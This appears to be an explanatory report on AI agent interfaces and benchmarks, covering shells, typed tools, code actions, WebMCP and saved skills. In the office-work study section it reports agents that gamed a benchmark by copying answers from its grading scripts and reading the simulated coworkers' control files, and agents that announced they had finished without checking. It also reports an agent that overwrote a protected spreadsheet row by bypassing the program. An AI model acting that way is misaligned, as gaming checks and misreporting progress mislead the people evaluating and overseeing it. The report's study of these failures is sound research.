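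### Finding and delivering information

Many everyday tasks end with a recommendation, a plan or a file instead of a click. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent, model and settings on 77 tasks of this kind, such as choosing a backpack or planning a trip. The agents worked from a command line in isolated containers with internet access, so the main results don't measure how well they click through websites.

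Most of these tasks have no single right answer, so people wrote a list of conditions for each one before the agents started. Software checks arithmetic and file formats, and a language model checks whether the web pages the agent cites support its claims. A model then grades each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, an agent needs a weighted score of at least 85% and no part below 3.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, passing 42 of the 77 tasks, or 54.55%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra passed 49.35%. The pass rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Opus 5.5 scored at least 75% on about 86% of the tasks, but at least 95% on only about 12%.

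The researchers then examined every part that lost points. For four of the best configurations, 57% of parts scored below 5, usually by one point. They divided the faults into three groups.

- **Research** accounted for 29.5 of the 57. Most often, an agent added details that its source didn't contain. A bookstore wanted ideas for its newsletter, and Opus 5.5 proposed a range of rewards for customers who referred friends. The page it cited supported only one of them.
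- **Understanding what the user needed** accounted for 16.5. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to visitors. GPT-6 Sol studied the market but didn't check whether local rules allowed such rentals.
- **Delivery** accounted for 11.3. This group includes files that contradicted each other and plans that were too general for the user's situation.

Cheaper configurations lost points on 76% of parts. They were much more likely to leave out a required file or use the wrong format, and one gave the wrong city for a conference even though the page it cited had the right one.

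Good answers can also go out of date, for example when the price of a recommended bag changes. The researchers regraded one set of results by checking the same claims against the current versions of the web pages. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30.

### Screens compared with direct interfaces

A direct interface, such as an API or a typed tool, lets the agent use a service's data or functions without going through a screen, and it usually takes fewer steps. Each time the agent looks at a screen, the model must read another screenshot or page outline, and the page may have changed since the last look.

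Agents can save time by performing several screen actions before checking the screen again. In OSWorld 2.0, this reduced Claude Opus 4.8's average rounds per task from 191 to 103, and its full score rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.6%. The cost per task fell only slightly, from about $76 to $72. Acting in batches works only when the agent can predict how the screen will look after each action.

Screen control can be expensive when the cost of failed attempts is included. Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per attempt and succeeded 20.6% of the time, so each fully completed task cost about $351. On ClawBench's shorter tasks, a completed task cost about $23 with Sonnet 4.6 and under $3 with GLM-5. Prices and models are changing quickly, and Simular's newer agent cost $15.70 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, or about $56 per completed task. These figures exclude the time a person spends checking which attempts succeeded.

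Agents are also getting faster. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

Direct access is not always more reliable. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside a spreadsheet file instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the file's structure intact, but missed a colleague's approval. The visible program may enforce rules that an agent bypasses by editing the file directly. An API can enforce the same rules if its developer builds them in.

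Controlling a browser may add little when an agent only needs to find information. Huang and colleagues tested the same agent on 25 of their tasks, with and without control of a browser. With the browser, it sorted product lists, changed a shop's currency and filled in a form for an insurance quote. It passed 32% of the tasks either way, and its average score was 78.4% with the browser and 77.4% with search alone. The sample was small, and the tasks didn't require the agent to place an order or change an account, which it couldn't do with search alone.

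Agents may do best when they can use both web pages and tools. Kerboua and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 79 tasks on music and video sites. It completed 26.6% when it could only use the pages, and 57.0% when it also had tools to transcribe speech and extract still images from a video. On one question about a video, the agent clicked the right thumbnail on the page and then used the tools. The transcript didn't mention soldering, but two of the still images showed a soldering iron.

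An older comparison suggests the same thing, though less clearly. With a limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 35.3% of tasks when it had both screen actions and MCP tools, according to the *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025). It completed 31.2% on OSWorld-Verified with screen actions alone. The two benchmarks aren't identical, so the tools may not have caused the difference.

### WebMCP: tools that come with the page

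WebMCP is a proposed web standard that would let a page offer typed tools to an agent in the user's browser. Engineers at Google and Microsoft developed the proposal in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium.

The developer of the restaurant's booking page could register a tool called `change_reservation`, with a description and a schema for the date and time. When the agent opens the page, the browser passes this definition to the agent. The agent then calls the tool instead of looking for the right buttons, and the page's code makes the change. A developer can also add labels to an existing web form so that the browser can turn it into a tool.

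An ordinary MCP server runs as a separate program and needs its own way to connect to the user's account. A WebMCP tool runs in the open page, so it can use the user's existing login. The user can also see the page change and take over if something goes wrong. But the agent has to visit the page before it can find the tool, and the tool is available only while the page is open.

Google began an early preview of WebMCP in Chrome in February 2026. It isn't clear how many websites have added tools since then, and none of the benchmarks above measures how much these tools help.

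As with other typed tools, the developer has to foresee each action. If the restaurant's page has a tool for changing a reservation but none for cancelling it, the agent has to look for the cancel button.

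## What changes when the agent's action is a program?

If the restaurant's server accepts requests from other programs, the agent can write a short program that sends the cancellation directly instead of looking for a cancel button. Researchers call this a code action, meaning that the agent writes a program and the harness runs it.

Code actions differ from ordinary tool calls even when both use the same tools. Suppose the user wants to move lunch with Ana to the first free time from one o'clock, and the agent also has a tool, `is_free`, that checks the calendar. It could write this:

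```python
for start in ["13:00", "13:30", "14:00"]:
    if not is_free("2026-12-10", start):
        continue
    try:
        move_event("lunch-with-ana", f"2026-12-10T{start}")
    except CalendarError:
        continue
    send_email("ana@bakery.example", "Lunch on Thursday",
               f"Could we meet at {start} instead?")
    break
```

The program loops over three possible times and skips any that are busy. If the calendar rejects a change, it tries the next time. Once a change succeeds, it messages Ana and stops. If one o'clock is taken and half past one is free, this takes four tool calls. An agent that makes these calls one at a time needs the model to read each result and write the next call, while here the model writes one program and reads one result at the end.

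However, the model has to plan for every outcome before it sees any of them. If two o'clock is the only free time, the program will book lunch then, even if the restaurant stops serving at two. A model that read each result might have noticed the problem.

### The travel-budget example

The savings are larger when the tools return a lot of data. Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which members of the engineering team exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. The agent has three tools. One lists the team members, one returns a person's expenses for a quarter, and one returns the budget for a given level of seniority.

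With ordinary tool calls, the agent gets a list of 20 people, requests each person's expenses, and looks up the budgets. More than 2,000 expense lines enter the model's context. The model then has to add up each person's flights, hotels and meals as it writes, and compare each total with the right budget.

With a code action, the model writes a script along these lines:

```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
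    lines = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over)
```

Python does the arithmetic, and the model receives only the printed result, two or three names with their totals. Anthropic says this reduces the data the model reads from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte. Anthropic's version of the script also fetches everyone's expenses at the same time. An agent can request several tools at once without code too, so the script may save less time than you would expect from the number of calls. Without the script, though, all the expense lines would still enter the context.

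Anthropic calls this feature programmatic tool calling. The developer marks the tools that a program may use, and Anthropic's software turns their definitions into Python functions. The model's script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access. When the script calls one of the functions, it pauses while the developer's program runs the tool. The result goes back to the script instead of to the model. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature that uses JavaScript. For each tool, the developer decides whether the model can call it directly, from a program, or either way.

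In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on a test of finding internal information rose less, from 25.6% to 28.5%. Anthropic says the feature helps little when a task needs only one call or when the model should see the intermediate results. In the travel example, a model reading the lines could question a laptop filed as a travel expense, but the script would add it to the total.

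### CodeAct and DynaSaur

Two research systems from 2024 showed what agents could gain from code actions. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, by researchers at the University of Illinois and Apple, introduced CodeAct, in which every action is a piece of Python. The paper compared these actions with ones written as plain text and as JSON, the format of the tool calls shown earlier.

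*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on 17 models. In one, the models had to make a single tool call at a time, so loops and combined calls couldn't help. Code was the best format for eight models, JSON for five and text for four. The strongest model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%).

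The other experiment had 82 tasks that usually needed several tools. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it averaged 5.5 turns, compared with more than 7.5 for the other formats. Since GPT-4 was worse at writing single calls as code, the advantage of code on the longer tasks probably came from being able to combine calls. Weak models gained much less from code. Most of the open models solved fewer than 5% of these tasks in any format, and the best open model did better with JSON than with code.

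DynaSaur, which Nguyen and colleagues published later that year, saved the agent's functions that ran successfully and let the agent search them by their descriptions. With GPT-4o, it correctly answered 38.2% of the questions in GAIA, a test that requires skills such as browsing the web and reading files. An agent from the AI company Hugging Face got 29.0% with the same model, and GPT-4o without agent software got 9.3%.

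The team then added the parts of DynaSaur one at a time, on a different portion of GAIA:

| Version of the agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Minimal version | 21.8% |
| With tools written by people | 35.2% |
| Also able to write its own actions | 38.8% |
| Also able to save them | 41.8% |

Human-written tools made the largest difference, since they included a web browser and a file reader, which suited the questions. Letting the agent write new actions added less than four percentage points on average, but it could determine whether the agent solved a particular task.

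In one task, an agent had to follow a path across a map in an Excel file and report the colour of the cell where the path ended. The file-reading tool returned the text in the cells but not their colours. An agent that could use only the ready-made tools called this one repeatedly until it ran out of steps. An agent that could write code tried the same tool, saw that the colours were missing, and opened the file with a Python library that could read them.

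This is close to what Chen had in mind in 2023. The developers had foreseen that agents would need to read spreadsheets, but not that a colour might matter. Nguyen and colleagues examined about 20 tasks that only the agent with code had solved, and found that the other agent had failed roughly 62% of them because its tools were insufficient. They chose these tasks because code had succeeded, so the figure can't show how often agents in general need to write their own actions.

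### What can the program reach?

A program can contain any loop or calculation, but it can change the outside world only through the systems its environment lets it access. There are three main designs.

| Design | What the program can reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic tool calling | A fixed catalogue of typed tools | The developer's choice of tools |
| Code over a service's whole interface | Everything in one company's API | The API and the permissions the user grants |
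| Open shell | Other programs, files and network addresses | The machine, its network and its stored passwords |

Programmatic tool calling lets the agent combine its tools in new ways, but it doesn't add new kinds of action. For example, if none of the tools can cancel a table reservation, a program that calls them in a loop can't cancel one either.

Cloudflare, which provides security and other network services for websites, has built the best-known example of letting an agent use a whole interface through code. Its API has more than 2,500 endpoints, the separate operations that other programs can request. The company started with a separate MCP server for each product, but couldn't keep up with so many endpoints by hand. According to *Code Mode*, a post by Carey on Cloudflare's blog, it then built one server with just two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, which both take JavaScript written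 by the agent.

Carey's example is a user who asks an agent to protect a website from a flood of malicious traffic. After reading some documentation, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It writes a program for `search()` that goes through Cloudflare's API specification, a machine-readable list of every endpoint, and picks out those related to firewalls and security rules.
2. It writes another search to find the exact names that Cloudflare uses for the different types of protection.
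3. It uses `execute()` to list the site's current rules, and discovers that protection against this kind of attack is already there.
4. It uses `execute()` again to fetch the details of those rules.

The example ends before the agent has changed any settings, but it shows how the agent can find a few operations among thousands without reading the whole specification. Defining the two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, whereas defining a separate tool for each endpoint would take 1.17 million, or nearly 470 per endpoint. This comparison leaves out the tokens the agent uses for its searches.

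When Cloudflare adds a product to its API, agents can use it at once, without anyone writing a new tool. This removes one source of gaps in a tool catalogue, because the company has to describe its API only once. But this covers only one company's API, so an agent that also needs GitHub and a database needs a connection to each, and Carey acknowledges that every additional server takes up more context. He gives no success rates, so the example is better evidence of lower token use than of reliability.

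An open shell gives the agent the widest range of actions, letting it contact any service the machine can reach, install software, or write a program in another language. Carey points out that this also gives an attacker more to exploit.

### When do programs work better than typed calls?

The format matters less than it did for some older models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests from a standard test of tool calling, with the same functions provided either as JSON tools or as Python functions. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with code.

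The average over all 14 was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% compared with 78.6%, because three OpenAI models each lost between 19 and 27 percentage points. They often wrote the two characters `\n` where a program needs a line break, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, was newer than several models that didn't have this problem, so age alone doesn't explain the problem.

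Programs were especially useful for large batches of tool calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could request 70 ordinary calls at once without omitting any, but it failed every test with 100. With a program, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with or without a program.

The functions in this study only returned the arguments the model gave them. In one task, the model had to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. The first function didn't return the circumference, so the model worked it out itself. The study therefore shows whether models can write correct calls, but not how well their programs handle real results.

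Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared ordinary MCP calls with programs, using 42 simulated tools for jobs such as billing and customer support. Three open models tried 119 tasks both ways. Rai then repeated the program test without the notes that described what each tool returned.

| Model | Ordinary calls | Programs, with notes on results | Programs, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
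| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Programs used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls. But without the notes, two of the models did much worse with programs than with ordinary calls. A program has to name the parts of a result before the result arrives. The travel script above works only if each expense has a field called `amount`. If the field is called `total_usd`, the script fails, while a model reading the expenses would still see the number. Anthropic advises developers to document what each tool returns, and Rai's results support that advice.

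Rai wrote the notes by hand, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tools. Gemma's gain with notes was also small enough to be due to chance. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a separate test on ten MCP servers, also found that programs saved time and tokens, but they introduced new security risks.

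### Five interfaces for office work

In September 2026, researchers led by Microsoft compared restricted programs with an open shell on realistic office tasks. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Bash, in the title, is a widely used shell. Each model worked with five interfaces:

- **Typed tools only.** The agent makes ordinary tool calls.
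- **Shell and typed tools.** The agent can use both.
- **Shell only.** The agent has no ready-made tools for the services.
- **Shell and saved tools.** The agent starts with a shell and a folder that lasts from one task to the next. Its instructions encourage it to save useful programs there.
- **Restricted programs.** The agent writes Python that can act only through the typed tools, as in programmatic tool calling.

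The benchmark TheAgentCompany simulates a software company. The agent uses chat, file storage, a code host and a project tracker, and can message 17 simulated coworkers. A typical task is to compare job applicants' CVs with hiring requirements given in a chat. The benchmark has no typed tools of its own, so the researchers wrote 60 to cover its 174 tasks.

The other benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent has 20 typed tools and works mainly with documents and spreadsheets, for example to review a contract or value a company.

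The table gives the average score, which includes credit for partly completed tasks, and the average cost per task.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% ($1.20) | 45.3% ($0.66) | 41.1% ($0.73) | 39.8% ($0.52) |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% ($0.55) | 66.3% ($0.60) | 47.2% ($0.60) | 45.5% ($0.42) |
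| Shell only | 69.4% ($0.37) | 67.1% ($0.56) | 48.5% ($0.48) | 44.6% ($0.40) |
| Shell and saved tools | 67.1% ($0.35) | 66.4% ($0.61) | 46.9% ($0.50) | 45.9% ($0.44) |
| Restricted programs | 52.9% ($0.64) | 45.1% ($0.54) | 40.1% ($0.61) | 37.8% ($0.48) |

The shell alone beat typed tools by 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 to 7.4 on APEX-Agents. It also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. With the shell, Opus 4.8 fully completed 50.6% of the tasks on TheAgentCompany, about twice as many as with typed tools.

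Adding typed tools to the shell changed average scores across both models by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The shell outscored restricted programs on both TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents, but the ability to write loops can't explain the gap, because both interfaces let the agent write code. On TheAgentCompany, restricted programs scored 3.5 points higher than ordinary calls to the same tools, and the shell outscored restricted programs by 21.2. On APEX-Agents, restricted programs scored 1.5 points lower than ordinary calls, which could be chance, and the shell outscored restricted programs by 7.7. Most of the shell's advantage over ordinary calls therefore came from something other than putting tool calls into a program.

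One likely reason is that the shell could use any operation the services offered, while the 60 typed tools covered only the parts of each service that the tasks seemed to need. The shell could also process files with other software. Training may matter too, since models get extensive practice with shell commands and probably much less with restricted programs.

Restricted programs also failed more often when they ran. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of them reported success, compared with 92.1% of shell calls and 93.3% of typed calls. Combining calls in one program doesn't seem to explain all the failures. The typical program made only two calls, and if each worked 93.3% of the time, the program would succeed about 87% of the time (0.933²). It would take about six calls to bring the rate down to 66%. Rai's experiment suggests that the models may also have misjudged what the tools would return.

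The two models saved 75 programs across both benchmarks and used 42 of them in later tasks. The most used program extracted text from files. The agents used it in 254 tasks, counting a task twice if both models used it there. Yet average scores were 1.6 points lower on TheAgentCompany and 0.2 points lower on APEX-Agents than with the shell alone, though again both differences could be due to chance.

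Saved programs weren't more reliable than new code either. Their success rate was nearly the same as new code's for Opus 4.8 and about five or six points lower for GPT-5.5, partly because GPT-5.5 called them with arguments they didn't accept. On the APEX-Agents tasks where agents used a saved program, they needed 63,000 more tokens on average than with the shell alone and scored almost the same.

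Reusing saved programs may have saved little effort on TheAgentCompany, where a typical shell call was only two lines long and a strong model could rewrite it about as easily as find an old version. On APEX-Agents, saved programs cut the median call from 12 lines to five, but the shorter calls didn't make the work better or cheaper.

The shell's advantage was largest in software engineering. In corporate law, all five interfaces had similar scores. The failures on APEX-Agents were mostly missed requirements, misapplied rules and wrong numbers, which are mistakes of judgement that a different interface doesn't correct. On TheAgentCompany, agents with typed tools often left work incomplete or couldn't access something they needed. Agents with a shell most often failed because they announced they had finished without checking.

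The shell also gave agents ways to cheat. During development, some found the benchmark's grading scripts online and copied the answers, and others read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers questions. TheAgentCompany blocked both methods before the runs it reports.

Mak and colleagues recommend the shell when a company can isolate the code it runs, and restricted programs when its rules require an approved list of tools. They add that these recommendations may not hold for models later than the two they tested, which have since had several successors.

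### When do ready-made tools still help?

Another September 2026 study, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues), suggests that the answer depends on the model. It tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from the French company Mistral. Sizes such as 30B are parameter counts in billions.

In one condition, the agent had a shell and seven other tools for reading, writing and searching files and fetching web pages. In the other, it had only the shell. This resembles the Microsoft study's comparison of "shell and typed tools" with "shell only", but for programming.

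They used SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems from GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-Bench, all tools | SWE-Bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
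| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Without the extra tools, the 30B model solved fewer than half as many SWE-Bench problems as it did with them. The 550B model solved slightly more, and its average cost per problem fell from $2.33 to $1.11. Mistral's model did much worse on SWE-Bench but better on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, though, only the 30B model's result was statistically significant, and the 550B model's gain was five tasks.

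Fan and colleagues read the agents' actions to find out why. The 30B model kept calling tools by names it had learned in training, even though the harness no longer offered them, instead of writing the equivalent shell commands. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after calls like these, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15.

Without the extra file tools, the 550B model used the shell to do more in each call. On SWE-Bench, it made 32% fewer calls. Its largest edit per problem typically grew from 18 lines to 54, and it re-edited files 1.5 times per problem instead of 4.6. With the file tools, it had spread the same work over many small edits, each requiring another step.

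Mistral's model seems to have favored different tools for different tasks. When it had every tool, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-Bench. Removing the file tools therefore changed little on Terminal-Bench but a lot on SWE-Bench, where the share of runs that ended before the model had edited any file rose from 1.2% with all the tools to nearly a third with only the shell.

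The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tools, because the file tools also came with automatic checks, such as a warning if the agent had introduced a syntax error, and the researchers changed the instructions to match each set of tools. They also ran each task only once. Even so, the 30B model's performance collapsed although the actions it could take hardly changed. This supports Chen's 2023 advice to remove AutoGPT's more powerful commands until models improved.

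The agent's design can also matter. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) limited two commercial coding agents to running code. On SWE-Bench, the change in cost was statistically significant for Codex with GPT-5.5, but not for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Do these results apply to cases nobody foresaw?

The 2026 experiments support part of Chen's proposal. An agent with a shell can perform operations that nobody has written a tool for, and strong models do better this way than with a tool catalogue designed for the task.

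TheAgentCompany may understate this advantage. The researchers wrote the typed tools after seeing the tasks, which developers of real agents usually can't do. A catalogue written without that knowledge would probably have more gaps, while the shell would be unaffected.

But every service in that benchmark had an API that the agent could already access. The researchers ran copies of the four services, so the agent didn't have to open an account or persuade a company to accept its requests. The services were also existing products with public documentation, and the models' training data probably included many examples of code for them. The tasks on APEX-Agents and SWE-Bench mostly involved files that the agent could open directly. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which compares shell agents with web agents and MCP tools, explicitly limits its question to what agents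 can do "when APIs are available".

These experiments therefore test new operations on accessible services, such as an unusual search of a company's files. They don't test services that have no API or that the agent has no permission to use, and the restaurant's booking site could easily fall into both groups.

Programs can still help when the only interface is a web page, because code can operate a browser. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes a whole program for a web task instead of choosing one click at a time. On 37 tasks in five web apps, it was 10.4 times as fast as Browser-Use, a standard browser agent, and its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher.

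But the system's programs used functions, such as `add_to_cart`, that a language model had written beforehand from records of earlier runs. When the researchers gave Browser-Use the same functions, its average accuracy across the three models tested rose from about 66% to 85%, compared with 94% for the full system. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from already knowing how to use the sites, while most of the speed gain came from the program. On a site it had never visited, the agent would first have to find out how the pages worked.

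A direct test of Chen's proposal would use services launched after the models were trained, with tasks chosen before anyone wrote tools for those tasks. Some of the services would have an API and others only a website. Researchers could then measure how often an agent's own code succeeds without ready-made tools or prior training on the service.

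## Does it help an agent to save the tools and skills it writes?

An agent that works out how to change a booking on an unfamiliar restaurant's website will have to work it out again next time unless it keeps what it learned. One way to keep it is to write a program that does the task and save it as a tool, which researchers call tool synthesis. Each saved tool is one more action the agent can choose, so the agent enlarges its action space as it works.

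The early evidence was mixed. DynaSaur gained a little from saving its actions, but the agents in the Microsoft-led study of office work gained nothing. Other studies from 2026 disagree even more widely. In some, agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In one, they did better with their own skills than with skills from human experts.

### Voyager and LATM

Two systems from May 2023 became models for later agents that save the code they write. One was Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, which used GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. One part of the system proposed the next goal, such as making a stone pickaxe. GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript program for that goal, ran it in the game, and revised it after reading any error messages. In a separate call, GPT-4 judged whether the agent had reached the goal. If it had, Voyager stored the program with a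 description of what the program did. For each later goal, Voyager retrieved the programs whose descriptions were most similar to the new task, and new programs could call old ones.

Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. Without its check on whether a goal had been reached, it found 73% fewer. In a new world, starting with an empty inventory, it reached all four of the new goals it was given. AutoGPT reached none of these goals on its own, but it reached some when given Voyager's library of saved skills.

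LATM ("large language models as tool makers"), by Tianle Cai and colleagues, split the work between two models. GPT-4 was given a few examples of one type of problem, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and wrote a Python function to solve it. It then tested the function on a few more examples and added notes on how to use it. The cheaper GPT-3.5 called the function for every new problem of that type, and did about as well as GPT-4 with the same function.

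Voyager saved programs so that an agent could build on its own work, while LATM saved them so that a strong model could do the hard part once for a weak one. Later systems mostly follow the same cycle, which for the restaurant might go like this:

1. **Propose.** The agent decides that changing a booking is worth a tool.
2. **Write.** It turns the steps that worked into a program, with the booking number and the new time as arguments.
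3. **Test.** It runs the program on another booking and checks the result.
4. **Store.** It saves the program with a name and a description.
5. **Retrieve.** Weeks later, it searches its library and finds the program.
6. **Revise.** The restaurant redesigns its site, the program fails, and the agent repairs or deletes it.

A mistake in a one-off program spoils one task, but if a mistake in a saved tool gets past the test in step 3, the agent will repeat it every time it uses the tool.

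### How a skill differs from a tool

Many agents now save skills rather than callable functions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, starts with a name and a description:

```markdown
---
name: change-restaurant-booking
description: Change the time of a booking on the Olive Tree website.
---
1. Open the booking from the link in the confirmation email.
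2. Check when the kitchen closes before choosing a time.
3. Run scripts/change_booking.py with the booking number and time.
4. Reload the page. The site sometimes confirms a change
   that it has not saved.
```

At first the agent sees only the skill's name and description. It reads the instructions if the skill looks useful, and opens the scripts and reference documents as needed. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and gave it in October 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP. Claude Code and Codex can both load the same folder.

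The harness runs a tool's code without showing it to the model, but a skill is a set of instructions that has no effect until the agent acts on it. The agent can skip a step, adapt the instructions to a redesigned page, or decide that they are wrong. It also has to understand them, and it needs a shell or some other tool to carry them out, so a skill doesn't add a new kind of action by itself.

Skills are easy to write, and people and agents have produced many of them. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted about two million in public sources by the spring of 2026, though some appear in more than one source. Of the 767,430 folders they could download, 60% contained only the `SKILL.md` file.

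### Saved tools on websites

By 2025, researchers had built systems that wrote tools for websites, but their papers disagreed about which models benefited more. SkillWeaver reported that weaker models gained more from its tools, while WALT reported the opposite. Each paper tested tools from a single model on only a few others.

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both systems with the same five models. They also tested a third system, Hybrid-Agent, which used human-written tools. The agents worked on WebArena's simulated sites, which include a shop, a forum and a map. They could always click and type as well as use the tools.

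- **Hybrid-Agent** has an average of 437 tools per site. They call the site's API directly.
- **SkillWeaver** has 88 per site. GPT-4o made up tasks for itself, solved them, and turned the successful runs into Python functions that operate the browser.
- **WALT** has 8 per site. GPT-5-mini identified the site's main functions, such as search, and wrote a tool for each.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without the tools and then with them. The three systems read web pages differently, so the fair comparison is between the two figures in each cell.

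| Model | Hybrid-Agent (human-written) | WALT (by GPT-5-mini) | SkillWeaver (by GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 26.2% → 42.7% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% |
| Mistral Large | 16.6% → 31.2% | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% |

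The human-written tools helped every model, by 12 to 20 percentage points. WALT's tools, which GPT-5-mini wrote, helped the three models weaker than GPT-5-mini, made no difference to GPT-5-mini itself, and slightly hurt GPT-5. SkillWeaver's tools consistently helped only GPT-5-nano, the one model clearly weaker than GPT-4o. Results were much the same on a second benchmark, with tasks that depend on images, except that the human-written tools added only 3 to 8 points.

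Lou and colleagues then varied which model wrote the tools. On the shop's administration site, SkillWeaver tools written by GPT-5 raised GPT-5-nano's success rate from 9.9% to 17.6% and GPT-5-mini's from 25.3% to 31.3%. GPT-5 gained only about one percentage point, or roughly two tasks, from its own tools. On the forum, WALT tools written by GPT-4o lowered GPT-5's success rate from 47.4% to 37.7%. The researchers conclude that writing tools mostly transfers ability from strong models to weaker ones. All five models have since been superseded, so the study can't show whether today's best models write tools that help themselves.

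The comparison also doesn't show that people write better tools than models do. The human-written tools call the sites' APIs, while the model-written ones mostly work through the pages, so the effect of who wrote a tool can't be separated from the effect of what it can reach. Hybrid-Agent's agent was also weaker to begin with, because it couldn't see screenshots. When the researchers added them, GPT-5's gain from the tools fell from 10.9 to 6.0 points on the administration site and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the forum. With WALT's way of reading pages and no saved tools, GPT-5 scored higher (52.9%) than it did with Hybrid-Agent's hundreds of APIs (49.9%).

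Many SkillWeaver tools, such as `search_and_mark_onsale`, were written to do a whole task at once, and agents never used a large share of them. Agents combined two or more tools in 52% of tasks with the human-written set, compared with 25% for SkillWeaver and 18% for WALT. Lou and colleagues recommend using tools for short, fixed operations and leaving the decisions to the model. All three sets increased the number of tokens agents used, and only WALT's reduced the number of steps.

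In a final test, the researchers rewrote SkillWeaver's functions as written instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with neither, probably because it could ignore a bad step. GPT-5-nano didn't benefit in the same way. A weak model may be better at calling functions than at interpreting instructions.

### Agents that write skills for themselves

SkillsBench measures how much skills help agents with 87 specialist tasks, such as finding flood risks in river data or building a spreadsheet. Agents pass or fail based on automatic tests. Each agent tries the tasks both without skills and with skills that people wrote or selected. Three of the agents also try them with skills they wrote themselves.

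In the latest version of the benchmark, the agent writes skills and tries the task in separate sessions. In the first, it gets the task and a guide to writing skills, is told not to solve the task, and saves one or more skill folders. In the second, it tries the task with those folders but without its reasoning from the first session.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
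|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. The first version of the study, from February 2026, found an average loss of only 1.3 points across five agents. In that version, the agent wrote down a procedure and then did the task in the same session, so it still remembered everything it had found out. The later version also used newer models and a slightly different set of tasks.

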